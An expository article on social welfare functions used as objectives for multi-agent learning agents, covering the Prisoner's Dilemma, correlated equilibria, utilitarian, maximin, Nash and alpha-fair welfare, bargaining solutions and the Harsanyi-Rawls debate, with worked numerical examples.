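# Social welfare functions as objectives for learning agents in games

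## Games, learning agents and the objective of a group

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the payoffs of several agents into one ranking of outcomes for the whole group. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs. The maximin function, which many writers call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the payoff of the worst-off agent. Economists and philosophers developed such rules to judge policies and institutions. Machine-learning researchers use them for a narrower purpose, to state what several programs should achieve together when they learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, and games with two agents and two actions each are enough to introduce nearly all of it.

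### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A payoff matrix shows what each agent gets for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the numbers from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 the column, and each cell gives agent 1's payoff V_1, then agent 2's payoff V_2.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
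|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing an action. A pure strategy always picks the same action, and a mixed strategy picks each action with some probability. Suppose agent 1 cooperates half of the time and agent 2 a quarter of the time, and they choose independently. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.125 for mutual cooperation, 0.375 for agent 1 cooperating alone, 0.125 for agent 2 cooperating alone and 0.375 for mutual defection. The expected payoffs are 1.375 for agent 1 and 2.625 for agent 2.

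A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Agent 1 therefore gets more by defecting in either case, and because the game is symmetric, so does agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

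An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, but the other three outcomes are, including the two in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste but does not determine how payoffs should be divided between the agents.

Other games have several equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers opera and the other football. Meeting at the opera gives the opera lover a payoff of 2 and the football fan 1. Meeting at the football reverses these payoffs, and going to different places gives both zero. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each goes to his or her own favourite with probability 2/3. They then miss each other with probability 5/9,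 and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a learning algorithm that "converged to a Nash equilibrium" in this game could have reached a payoff of 2 or of 2/3, so reporting convergence is not a claim about performance.

The couple can do better by tossing a coin that both can see and going to the opera on heads and the football on tails. Each then expects a payoff of 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin, since turning up alone gives a payoff of zero. If they tossed separate coins, they would meet only half of the time and expect 0.75 each. A joint policy in which the agents act on a shared random signal is called a correlated policy. For software agents, the signal can be a random seed that every agent reads before acting.

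The signal can also differ between agents. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6; if one goes straight, that driver gets 7 and the other 2; if neither swerves, both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability two thirds and expects about 4.67. Suppose instead that a mediator picks "both swerve" with probability one half and each of the two outcomes where only one driver swerves with probability one quarter, then tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver told to swerve faces a two-thirds chance that the other was also told to swerve, and expects 14/3 whether or not they obey. Neither has a reason to deviate, so the scheme is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver expects 5.25. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement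 Learning*, works out another for the same payoffs, with probability one third on each of the three outcomes that avoid a crash and an expected payoff of 5 for each driver. Murphy lists it as the game's only correlated equilibrium, but there are infinitely many. In all such schemes, the agents need the signal every time they act.

### From matrices to learning agents

A reinforcement learner is a program that acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Training typically begins with a poor policy. The program tries different actions, and the training algorithm makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected.

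An agent's objective is its reward over time, which designers usually discount by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a corridor of three cells in which a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The value V of always walking right from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.98. From the first cell, which is one step further from the reward, the value is about 0.86.

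With several learners the setting becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At each step all agents observe the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the joint action together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent i receives a reward r_i of its own. Agent i's value is

V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ],

where E stands for the expectation under the policies of all the agents. A payoff matrix is the special case with one state and one step. The definition does not depend on what kind of program the agents are: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for language models, with a separate value for each model, and its baseline method updates each model's policy independently.

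Each agent has its own value, which depends on every agent's policy. Agent 1 can treat agent 2 as part of the environment and apply an ordinary single-agent algorithm, an approach called independent learning. But agent 2 is learning too, so, as Murphy notes, agent 1's environment keeps changing even when the rules of the game stay fixed.

### Why one agent needs no welfare function

With a single agent, each policy has one value, so any two policies can be ranked and "maximise reward" is a definite objective. With several agents, a joint policy yields a list of values (V_1, …, V_n), and two lists cannot always be ranked. The payoffs (3, 3) are better than (1, 1) on any reasonable view, because both agents gain. Whether (3, 3) is better than (5, 0) depends on how one weighs the first agent's loss of 2 against the second agent's gain of 3, and the payoff matrix does not include these weights.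 Garrido-Merchán observes that for one agent, Pareto-optimality, maximising the sum and maximising the minimum all reduce to maximising that agent's payoff, which is why single-agent learning avoids these normative questions.

A welfare function is needed whenever there are several rewards to combine, even if there is only one agent. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022), for example, uses one for a single agent whose reward has several dimensions.

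Murphy remarks that a central learner could control every agent's actions, but that for games with differing rewards "it may be impossible to define a single scalar reward across all agents". That seems too strong, since one can always add the rewards together. It is harder to justify pursuing the sum rather than some other combination, and nothing in the game itself determines which to choose.

How much the choice of welfare function matters depends on how the agents' rewards are related. In a common-payoff game all agents receive the same reward, so the sum, the minimum and every other function that rises when everyone gains rank the outcomes identically. Reaching the best outcome can still be hard. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents have three actions each. Both get 10 if both pick the first action, 6 if both pick the second and 4 if both pick the third. A mix of the first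 and the second gives both −20, and any other mismatch gives both 0. Against a partner that is still choosing at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Two independent learners therefore drift to the third action and get 4 each, whereas a central controller would pick the first action for both and get them 10 each. Changing the welfare function would not help, because the agents already agree on which outcome is best.

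Zero-sum games are at the other extreme. One agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and the utilitarian sum ranks all outcomes as equal.

Mixed-motive games lie between fully cooperative and fully competitive games, and welfare functions suit them best. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a team in which every player wants to win but would also like to score the goals personally. In that example, private incentives still mostly serve the team. In a social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, they run against the group's interest, and according to the review, simply training each agent on its own reward is likely to give poor results. The review also describes "the collective good" as ambiguous, since it could mean, for example, the sum of rewards or the reward of the worst-off agent.

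Whoever designs the system must choose between such candidates. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Welfarist Control Design*, where a grid operator must cut the output of several small electricity producers because the lines cannot carry all of it. The operator can minimise either the total energy lost or the largest individual cut. Both aims are reasonable and have some backing in regulation, but they can lead to different cuts for the same producers.

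### Two meanings of "social welfare function"

The economist Kenneth Arrow used "social welfare function" in a different sense, which readers from voting theory will have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that his function takes a profile of preference orderings, one per person, and returns a social ordering of the alternatives. An ordering records how a person ranks the alternatives, but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. His impossibility theorem concerns functions of this kind.

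In multi-agent learning, a social welfare function ranks outcomes by the payoffs V_1, …, V_n themselves, usually by computing a single number W(V_1, …, V_n), whereas an Arrow function uses only each agent's ranking of the outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agent 1's payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 50 and the other payoffs stay the same, both agents still rank the four outcomes as before. An Arrow function therefore receives the same input and must return the same social ordering. The utilitarian sum, however, now ranks that outcome first, with a total of 50 against 6 for mutual cooperation.

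The economist Amartya Sen connected the two senses. In his version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each individual has a numerical welfare function over the alternatives, and a "social welfare functional" turns the profile of these functions into a social ranking. How much of the numerical information the functional may use depends on which comparisons between individuals one takes to be meaningful.

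Hall and colleagues present a theorem that partly explains why the ranking should depend only on the payoffs. They work with costs, so lower is better, and consider a rule that gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible profile of individual cost functions over at least three outcomes. The rule must meet three conditions: x must rank above y if everyone's cost is lower under x, the ranking of x and y must depend only on the agents' costs at those two outcomes, and small errors in the costs must not upset the ranking. Any rule that meets these conditions amounts to ranking outcomes by one continuous function of the individual costs. The designer can then ignore every other feature of the outcomes, which is convenient but restrictive. They also cite research in which people's acceptance of an allocation depends partly on the procedure that produced it, and a function of final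 payoffs ignores the procedure unless the payoffs already account for it.

### Maximin strategy and maximin welfare

The word "maximin" has a second use in game theory, and it is easy to confuse with the first. An agent's maximin strategy is the one that guarantees it the most if the others do their worst to it. The guaranteed amount is the agent's security value:

security value of agent i = max over i's own policy of (min over the others' policies of V_i).

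Maximin welfare concerns the whole group:

best maximin welfare = max over the joint policy of (min over the agents i of V_i).

The inner minimum runs over hostile behaviour in the first formula and over the members of the group in the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent secures 1 by defecting, because the opponent can always hold it to that. Mutual cooperation gives the best maximin welfare, with 3 for the worst-off agent. So a pair of agents that both play their maximin strategies ends up in mutual defection, well short of the maximin optimum. (Garrido-Merchán calls maximin welfare "egalitarian"; here that word covers the wider family of functions that favour equality.)

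A security value also differs from the value an agent happens to obtain. In a two-state zero-sum game that Garrido-Merchán works through, one fixed pair of policies gives agent 1 a value of 6.71, although its security value is 4.74. The surplus arises because the opponent plays badly, and it would vanish against a better opponent.

### Three roles for a welfare function

A welfare function can be a training target, meaning the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to increase. Fan and colleagues, for example, maximise the expected welfare of a vector of long-term rewards. A welfare function can also be used to choose among several equilibria. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare as a plausible goal for learning in mixed-motive games. Finally, a welfare function can be used to evaluate play afterwards. *Comparative Evaluation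 of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) counts how often the algorithms come within 5 percent of the largest sum, or the largest product, of payoffs that any combination of strategies could reach.

The same social welfare function can give different results depending on whether it is used to select an equilibrium, train agents or evaluate outcomes. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian selector must choose mutual defection because it is the only equilibrium. When utilitarian welfare is the training objective, the target is mutual cooperation. When it is used for evaluation, mutual defection scores 2 out of a possible 6.

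## The welfare functions and how they rank outcomes

Suppose a designer must rank four outcomes for two agents: A = (20, 2), B = (12, 5), C = (8, 7) and D = (5, 5). Agent 1 does best in A and agent 2 in C. Each outcome comes first under some measure that economists or engineers use. D comes first under a popular measure, even though both agents get more in C.

### Four conditions

Economists judge welfare functions by the conditions they satisfy. One is the Pareto condition, which has a weak and a strong form. Weak Pareto requires outcome x to rank above outcome y if every agent gets more in x. Strong Pareto also requires this if some agents get more and none gets less. Weak Pareto is enough to rank C above D, but ranking B above D takes strong Pareto, because agent 2 gets 5 in both B and D.

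Anonymity requires that swapping payoffs between agents leaves the ranking unchanged, so (20, 2) and (2, 20) must tie. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this impartiality and treats it, along with Pareto, as uncontroversial. Hall and colleagues, however, note that it may not suit cases where some agents have priority, and a designer can then give agents different weights. With equal weights, every function below that depends only on payoffs satisfies anonymity.

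The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle applies to transfers from a better-off agent to a worse-off one that narrow the gap between them and keep the total unchanged, such as a move from (12, 5) to (10, 7). The weak version requires that such a transfer never lower an outcome's rank, and the strict version requires that it always raise the rank.

Monotonicity, as Stastny and colleagues word it, requires that a rise in the payoffs of any joint policy should not make any agent worse off. This is very hard to satisfy. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they agree. If (3, 5) is the only possible agreement, any sensible rule picks it, and likewise if (4, 4) is the only one. Now make both available. Picking (3, 5) gives agent 1 less than it got when (4, 4) was the only agreement, and picking (4, 4) gives agent 2 less than it got when (3, 5) was the only one. A lottery between them gives each agent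 less, in expectation, than it got in those same cases. So any rule that accepts a lone improvement violates monotonicity, including every function in the next three subsections.

### The sum, the minimum and leximin

The utilitarian function is

W = V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n.

The rationale for summing payoffs is that a unit of payoff counts the same whoever receives it. The sum satisfies strong Pareto, but it satisfies only the weak transfer principle because a transfer leaves it unchanged. This is also the main objection to it, since (20, 2) ties with (11, 11). In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) write welfare as a weighted average of individual utilities, with weights that a planner chooses, and point out that setting all the weights to 1 is itself a value judgement.

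Maximin welfare is

W = min(V_1, V_2, …, V_n).

Ranking outcomes by the worst-off agent's utility protects that agent from being sacrificed for a larger total, but it ignores everyone else. This rule ranks (5, 5) above (4.99, 1000). It satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto, since it ranks (0, 0, 0) level with (0, 100, 100). It also satisfies the weak transfer principle, since a transfer between two agents who are both above the minimum changes nothing. Hall and colleagues also consider functions based on some other single position, such as the best-off or median agent. Of these single-position functions, only the one based on the worst-off agent satisfies a transfer requirement.

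Leximin breaks maximin's ties. It sorts each payoff vector from smallest to largest and compares the smallest entries, then the second smallest if those are equal, and so on. B therefore ranks above D, because their smallest entries are both 5 but B's second entry is 12 and D's is 5. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto and the strict transfer principle, but it keeps maximin's absolute priority for the worst-off. It is also sensitive to small errors in learned values. It ranks (5, 12) above (5, 5) but below (5.001, 5.001), so an error of 0.001 can reverse the ranking of two outcomes that differ by about 7 units in agent 1's payoff. Maximin's ranking reverses at the same point, but the two outcomes have nearly equal values under maximin. No single number can represent the leximin order over all real-valued payoffs, which is awkward for a learning algorithm that needs a number to increase.

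### Subtracting inequality

A designer who finds the sum too indifferent to inequality may subtract a penalty:

W = V_1 + V_2 − k |V_1 − V_2|.

The formula is easier to judge after a small rearrangement. Write m for the smaller payoff and M for the larger. Then

W = (1 + k) m + (1 − k) M.

This function equals the sum of the payoffs when k = 0 and twice the minimum payoff when k = 1. When k is between 0 and 1, both weights are positive, and the function satisfies strong Pareto and the strict transfer principle. When k is greater than 1, the better-off agent's payoff has a negative weight, and the function violates even weak Pareto. For example, with k = 2, (3, 3) scores 6 and (4, 10) scores 14 − 2 × 6 = 2, although both agents prefer (4, 10).

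The limit on the penalty tightens as the group grows. If the penalty is k times the sum of the gaps over all pairs, the best-off of n agents has weight 1 − k(n − 1), which becomes negative once k exceeds 1/(n − 1), or 1/9 for ten agents. Stastny and colleagues use a similar function in their experiments. It penalizes the expected gap between discounted running totals of the two agents' rewards, and a parameter sets the size of the penalty.

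Dropping the sum altogether and minimising inequality is worse. The Gini index is the usual measure:

G = (sum of |V_i − V_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2n² × average payoff).

The Gini index is zero when all payoffs are equal, whatever their level. In an example from Hall and colleagues, the costs (1, 2) have an index of 1/6 and the costs (3, 3) have an index of 0, so a system that minimises the index picks (3, 3), which is worse for both agents. The same happens with payoffs, where outcome D ranks first with an index of 0 and outcome C second with 1/30. Hall and colleagues find the same fault in the Jain index, the coefficient of variation and the Hoover index. Such indices can be useful for describing a distribution, but they make bad training targets. One repair that Hall and colleagues describe keeps the average in the formula. For payoffs, the formula becomes average × (1 − cG), where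 G is the Gini index and c is between 0 and 1, and it satisfies strong Pareto.

The generalised Gini function puts weights on positions directly. Sort the payoffs so that V_(1) is the smallest and V_(n) the largest, and take

W = w_1 V_(1) + w_2 V_(2) + … + w_n V_(n), with w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ … ≥ w_n ≥ 0.

The functions in this family are weighted sums of the agents' utilities, sorted from lowest to highest. Equal weights give the sum, and weights of (1, 0, …, 0) give maximin. The family also includes the two-agent penalty if k is at most 1. Because no weight can be negative, a function satisfies weak Pareto if at least one weight is positive, but strong Pareto requires all of them to be positive. Strictly decreasing weights satisfy the strict transfer principle. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) uses weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

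The objection to weighting agents by rank is that an agent who gets the same payoff in two outcomes can still affect which one ranks higher. Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, from the worst-off agent to the best-off, and two agents can get either (4, 12) or (6, 7). If a third agent gets 0 in both cases, the first option wins by 5 to 4.75. If it gets 8 in both, the second wins by 11.5 to 11. This never happens with the sum or leximin. Whether it is a fault depends on whether one thinks a fair division between two agents should reflect how others are doing.

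### Products and powers

Nash welfare multiplies the payoffs:

W = V_1 × V_2 × … × V_n.

Maximising the product of positive payoffs is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the ranking depends on proportional changes in payoffs. Doubling one agent's payoff exactly offsets halving another's, whatever units each payoff is measured in. Engineers call this rule proportional fairness, and according to Hall and colleagues it is used at scale across the Internet. In their grid example, maximising the sum of the logarithms of the accepted outputs never cuts off any producer, because the logarithm falls without limit as output approaches zero.

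With positive payoffs, Nash welfare satisfies strong Pareto and the strict transfer principle, but its ranking depends on where zero lies. Adding 100 to agent 1's payoff in all four outcomes moves C above B, though nothing about the choice has changed. All outcomes that contain a zero payoff tie, and two negative payoffs multiply to a positive score, so (−3, −3) scores 9. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero, and every agent's payoff must stay above it.

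Alpha-fairness puts the sum, Nash welfare and maximin on one scale:

W = Σ V_i^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

W = Σ log V_i for α = 1.

A small gain to an agent with payoff V is worth V^(−α) per unit. If agent 2 has half of agent 1's payoff, a unit for agent 2 counts the same as one for agent 1 when α = 0, twice as much when α = 1 and four times as much when α = 2. The top-ranked outcome is A at α = 0.5, B at α = 1 and C at α = 2. For positive payoffs, every function in the family satisfies strong Pareto, and those with α > 0 also satisfy the strict transfer principle. The formula doesn't determine which α to choose, and like the product, it needs payoffs with a meaningful zero. A large α also makes training harder, because the score then depends almost entirely on the smallest payoff and magnifies any error in estimating it.

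### Gains over a disagreement point

In bargaining, the payoffs d_1 and d_2 that the agents get if they fail to agree serve as a natural zero. Three standard solutions use this zero.

- Nash: maximise (V_1 − d_1)(V_2 − d_2).
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: choose the Pareto-optimal outcome at which (V_1 − d_1)/(V_2 − d_2) equals the ratio of the largest gains the two agents could each hope for.
- Kalai's egalitarian solution: maximise min(V_1 − d_1, V_2 − d_2).

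The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, while Kalai's solution aims for equal gains. The utilitarian choice does not depend on the disagreement point, because subtracting d_1 + d_2 from every total does not change their order.

Suppose two agents can adopt an even plan worth (3, 3), a lopsided plan worth (10, 2), or any lottery between them, and get (0, 0) if they don't agree. The sum and the Nash solution pick the lopsided plan, which has a higher total than the even plan (12 against 6) and a higher product (20 against 9). Kalai's solution picks the even plan. Kalai-Smorodinsky picks the lopsided plan with probability of about 0.68, which gives expected payoffs of (7.74, 2.32), or 77 percent of the most each agent could get. If agent 2's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 1, the Nash solution moves to a lottery worth (8.5, 2.21), while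 the sum still picks the lopsided plan. Many people object to bargaining solutions that depend on disagreement payoffs in this way, because an agent with a strong fallback gets more whether or not it deserves that fallback.

These solutions apply the transfer principle to gains and can violate it for payoffs. If d = (4, 0), moving one unit from agent 1 to agent 2 turns (9, 7) into (8, 8) and lowers the Nash product from 35 to 32. Anonymity likewise holds only if swapping the agents also swaps their disagreement payoffs. A drawback of Kalai-Smorodinsky is that an option nobody would choose can change the outcome by raising the highest payoff one agent could hope for.

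Stastny and colleagues list Kalai-Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution as Pareto-optimal and monotone, but under their definition of monotonicity, neither can be both. When the even plan is the only one, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives agent 2 a payoff of 3, and adding the lopsided plan lowers this to 2.32. Kalai-Smorodinsky does satisfy a narrower condition, under which an agent does not lose when the options grow but the other agent's best possible payoff stays the same. The egalitarian solution is monotone only in the version that requires exactly equal gains and discards any surplus, turning an available (3, 5) into (3, 3). Stastny and colleagues require a Pareto-optimal outcome, which brings back the conflict between (3, 5) and (4, 4).

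### The rankings side by side

The table scores the four outcomes under each function, with a disagreement point of (4, 0) for the bargaining solutions.

| Function | A (20, 2) | B (12, 5) | C (8, 7) | D (5, 5) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 22 | 17 | 15 | 10 | A, B, C, D |
| Maximin | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | C, B = D, A |
| Leximin | – | – | – | – | C, B, D, A |
| Sum minus 0.5 × gap | 13 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10 | C, B, A, D |
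| Sum minus 2 × gap | −14 | 3 | 13 | 10 | C, D, B, A |
| Nash welfare | 40 | 60 | 56 | 25 | B, C, A, D |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.40 | C, B, D, A |
| Generalised Gini, weights 1 and 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 7.5 | A, B = C, D |
| Nash bargaining | 32 | 40 | 28 | 5 | B, A, C, D |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | – | – | – | – | picks B |
| Kalai's egalitarian solution | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | B, C, A, D |
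| Gini index (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0 | D, C, B, A |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects one outcome and does not rank the rest. Stastny and colleagues express it as minimizing the gap between two ratios. In this example, B has the smallest gap, but whether A or C comes second depends on which agent is labeled agent 1.

The disagreement point matters as much as the choice of formula. Outcome C is best for the worse-off agent, but B gives the larger minimum gain because agent 1 would already get 4 at the disagreement point. The generalised Gini function used here doubles the weight on the worse-off agent but still ranks A first. Wanting "some concern for equality" is therefore not enough to determine which outcome a designer should choose.

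### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Utilitarians long took it for granted that people's welfare should be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for this view. He published them in the 1950s, and the two best-known start from choice under risk.

The welfare functions rely on expected-utility theory, which turns a person's preferences over gambles into numbers. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. If someone is indifferent between getting a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the strawberry gets 0.7. If the person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the number for any gamble is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its outcomes.

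The first argument uses an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group and who, in each person's place, would share that person's preferences. If the observer is rational in the expected-utility sense, they value each outcome at the average of the individual utilities. For a fixed group, the average and the sum give the same ranking. With the four outcomes above, the observer expects 11 from A and 7.5 from C, and chooses A.

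The second argument, the aggregation theorem of 1955, does not rely on an imaginary observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises: the group's ranking of gambles satisfies expected-utility theory, each individual's ranking does too, and the group ranking satisfies the Pareto condition for gambles. If all three hold, a sum of individual utilities, on suitable scales, represents the group ranking.

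Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people, Ann and Bob. Let W(a, b) be the group's score when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. The first yields (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second yields (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both, so by Pareto the two tosses are equally good. Expected-utility theory then gives

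½ W(a, b) + ½ W(0, 0) = ½ W(a, 0) + ½ W(0, b),

and so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Next, Ann is indifferent between a for certain and a probability a of her best outcome, and Bob gets 0 either way. By Pareto again, W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the result is a weighted sum:

W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

The weights depend on how one scales Ann's utility against Bob's, and equal weights on a common scale require a further premise of impartiality. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise that a group's ranking must obey expected-utility theory.

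Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the theorem but questioned its interpretation. Expected-utility numbers describe a person's choices between gambles and may not measure how well off the person is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example where utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total well-being as one person with 10 and another with 0. But the utilities add up to 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours equality of well-being and is not utilitarian in the traditional sense. The theorem then ties one's view of inequality to one's view of risk, so anyone who thinks it wise to be cautious when gambling with well-being must also give priority to the worse-off.

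Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before expected-utility theory gave it one, so Harsanyi could not have confused utility with some other quantity, and the dispute would be about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected-utility theory, but still finds a proposed defence of Harsanyi inadequate on normative grounds.

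Part of this dispute disappears for learning agents, because an agent that maximises expected discounted reward treats its total reward as an expected-utility number by construction. The remaining question is whether those numbers measure anything the designer wants to add up. A reward that a programmer tuned to speed up training may guide behaviour well and still be a poor measure of how much an outcome matters to the person the agent serves.

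### Rawls's case for the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also asked what principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or social position. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they have no probabilities. Rawls reached the opposite conclusion to Harsanyi, arguing that they would judge principles by the worst position they might occupy. Gray, in *Harsanyi and Rawls*, lists three of his reasons: a rational person is cautious when the decision is this important, need not care only about maximising wealth or power, and can apply leximin with modest information about people's utilities. Arrow and others questioned whether maximin follows from the veil of ignorance.

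Rawls drew from this the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. He applied it to the basic institutions of a society, not to the payoffs of a single game. He measured advantage not in utility but in "primary goods" such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people want whatever their other aims. Equal basic liberties take priority over the principle and cannot be traded away.

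Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, replied that maximin is a poor way to handle risk. Someone who followed it would turn down a far better job in another city because the flight there might crash. He also argued that, as a moral rule, it discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune, including good health or talent. Rawls had written in 1974 that he never meant maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. That answers the flight example but does not answer the second objection, because a society that gives absolute priority to its worst-off group can still impose large losses on others for a tiny gain.

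Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is fundamentally moral. Leaving probabilities out, as Rawls does, expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while assuming an equal chance of being each person, as Harsanyi does, expresses impersonality. Alpha-fairness allows a more pragmatic reading, because it ranks outcomes exactly as an observer would who had an equal chance of being each agent and constant relative risk aversion α over payoffs. Harsanyi's sum is the case without risk aversion (α = 0), and maximin is the limit as α goes to infinity. Harsanyi would object that if the payoffs are expected-utility numbers, they already include each person's attitude to risk, so applying a concave function to them counts it twice.

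Machine-learning papers that maximise the smallest payoff and call it Rawlsian use Rawls's formula without his argument for it. His reasons for caution mostly do not apply in a game with modest stakes, known probabilities and many repetitions. Maximin may still be the right objective there, for instance because the system has promised every user a minimum standard, but it needs a justification other than Rawls's.

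### Equal say

Every function so far uses only payoffs. Caiata and colleagues object that fairness also depends on who has a say. In their example, two children rank three car seats in the same order: front, back right, back left. One child always gets the back right seat, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. Their average outcomes may be equal, even though only one child ever sits in front.

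One formalisation of procedural fairness applies to multi-agent bandits, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and each pick gives every agent a reward. A policy assigns a probability to each arm. It is procedurally fair if the total probability can be divided into equal shares, one per agent, with each agent's share wholly on its favourite arms. Suppose agents 1 and 2 get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and agent 3 gets the reverse. The utilitarian policy always picks the first arm. The policy that equalises expected rewards picks each arm with probability 1/2. The procedurally fair policy picks the first arm with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

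Nash welfare does not guarantee equal say either. In another example from Caiata and colleagues, agent 1 gets 1 from the first arm and 0.99 from the second, while agent 2 gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. The product is largest if the system always picks the second arm, so agent 1 never gets its favourite. They prove that in some games no procedurally fair policy maximises the sum, and that in some games none minimises inequality. To find a fair policy, they keep the Nash product but replace each agent's reward with the total probability that the policy assigns to that agent's favourite arms.

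The best policy under each objective was computed in 7,776 artificial games. The procedurally fair policies reached on average 97 percent of the largest possible sum. Policies that optimised outcomes scored between 0.67 and 0.87 on procedural fairness, where 1 is perfect. In a game built from the rankings of 50 real voters, the fair policy reached 90 percent of the largest sum, and the utilitarian policy scored 0.38 on procedural fairness. The equality scores are less informative. In the artificial games they were between 0.97 and 1 for every objective, partly because the measure squares differences that are already below 1.

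The averages also don't show how much reward agents can lose under equal say. In the two-agent example, equal say requires a probability of 1/2 for each arm, which raises agent 1's expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts agent 2's from 1 to 0.5. It can even leave every agent worse off. Suppose each of two agents has a favourite arm that gives it a reward of 1 and the other agent 0, and a third arm gives both 0.9. The definition forbids the third arm, so each agent's expected reward is 0.5 when both could get 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of representation and say that they are not a defect. But the same Pareto failure rules out the Gini index as an objective, and agents with a truly equal say would presumably vote for the third arm.

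## What each function selects in two-player matrix games

Solving a game under a welfare function means finding the joint policy that maximizes the function. Self-interested agents will keep to that policy only if it is also an equilibrium. In small games, one can find the policy and check whether it is an equilibrium by hand for the utilitarian sum, maximin and Nash welfare. The Nash product below multiplies the payoffs directly, which is equivalent to using a disagreement point of (0, 0).

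### What a shared coin adds

With a shared coin, the agents can avoid the mismatches that come from randomising separately. They can assign a probability to each joint action and so reach any weighted average of the outcomes in the payoff matrix. On a graph of V_1 against V_2, each outcome in the matrix is a point, and the shared coin lets the agents also reach any point on the lines between these outcomes or in the area the lines enclose.

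The coin never raises the highest attainable sum, because the expected sum is an average of the sums of individual outcomes, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. But it can raise the minimum and the product, because a mixture of two lopsided outcomes may be more even than either one. For the couple choosing between opera and football, a fair coin raises the smaller expected payoff from 1 to 1.5.

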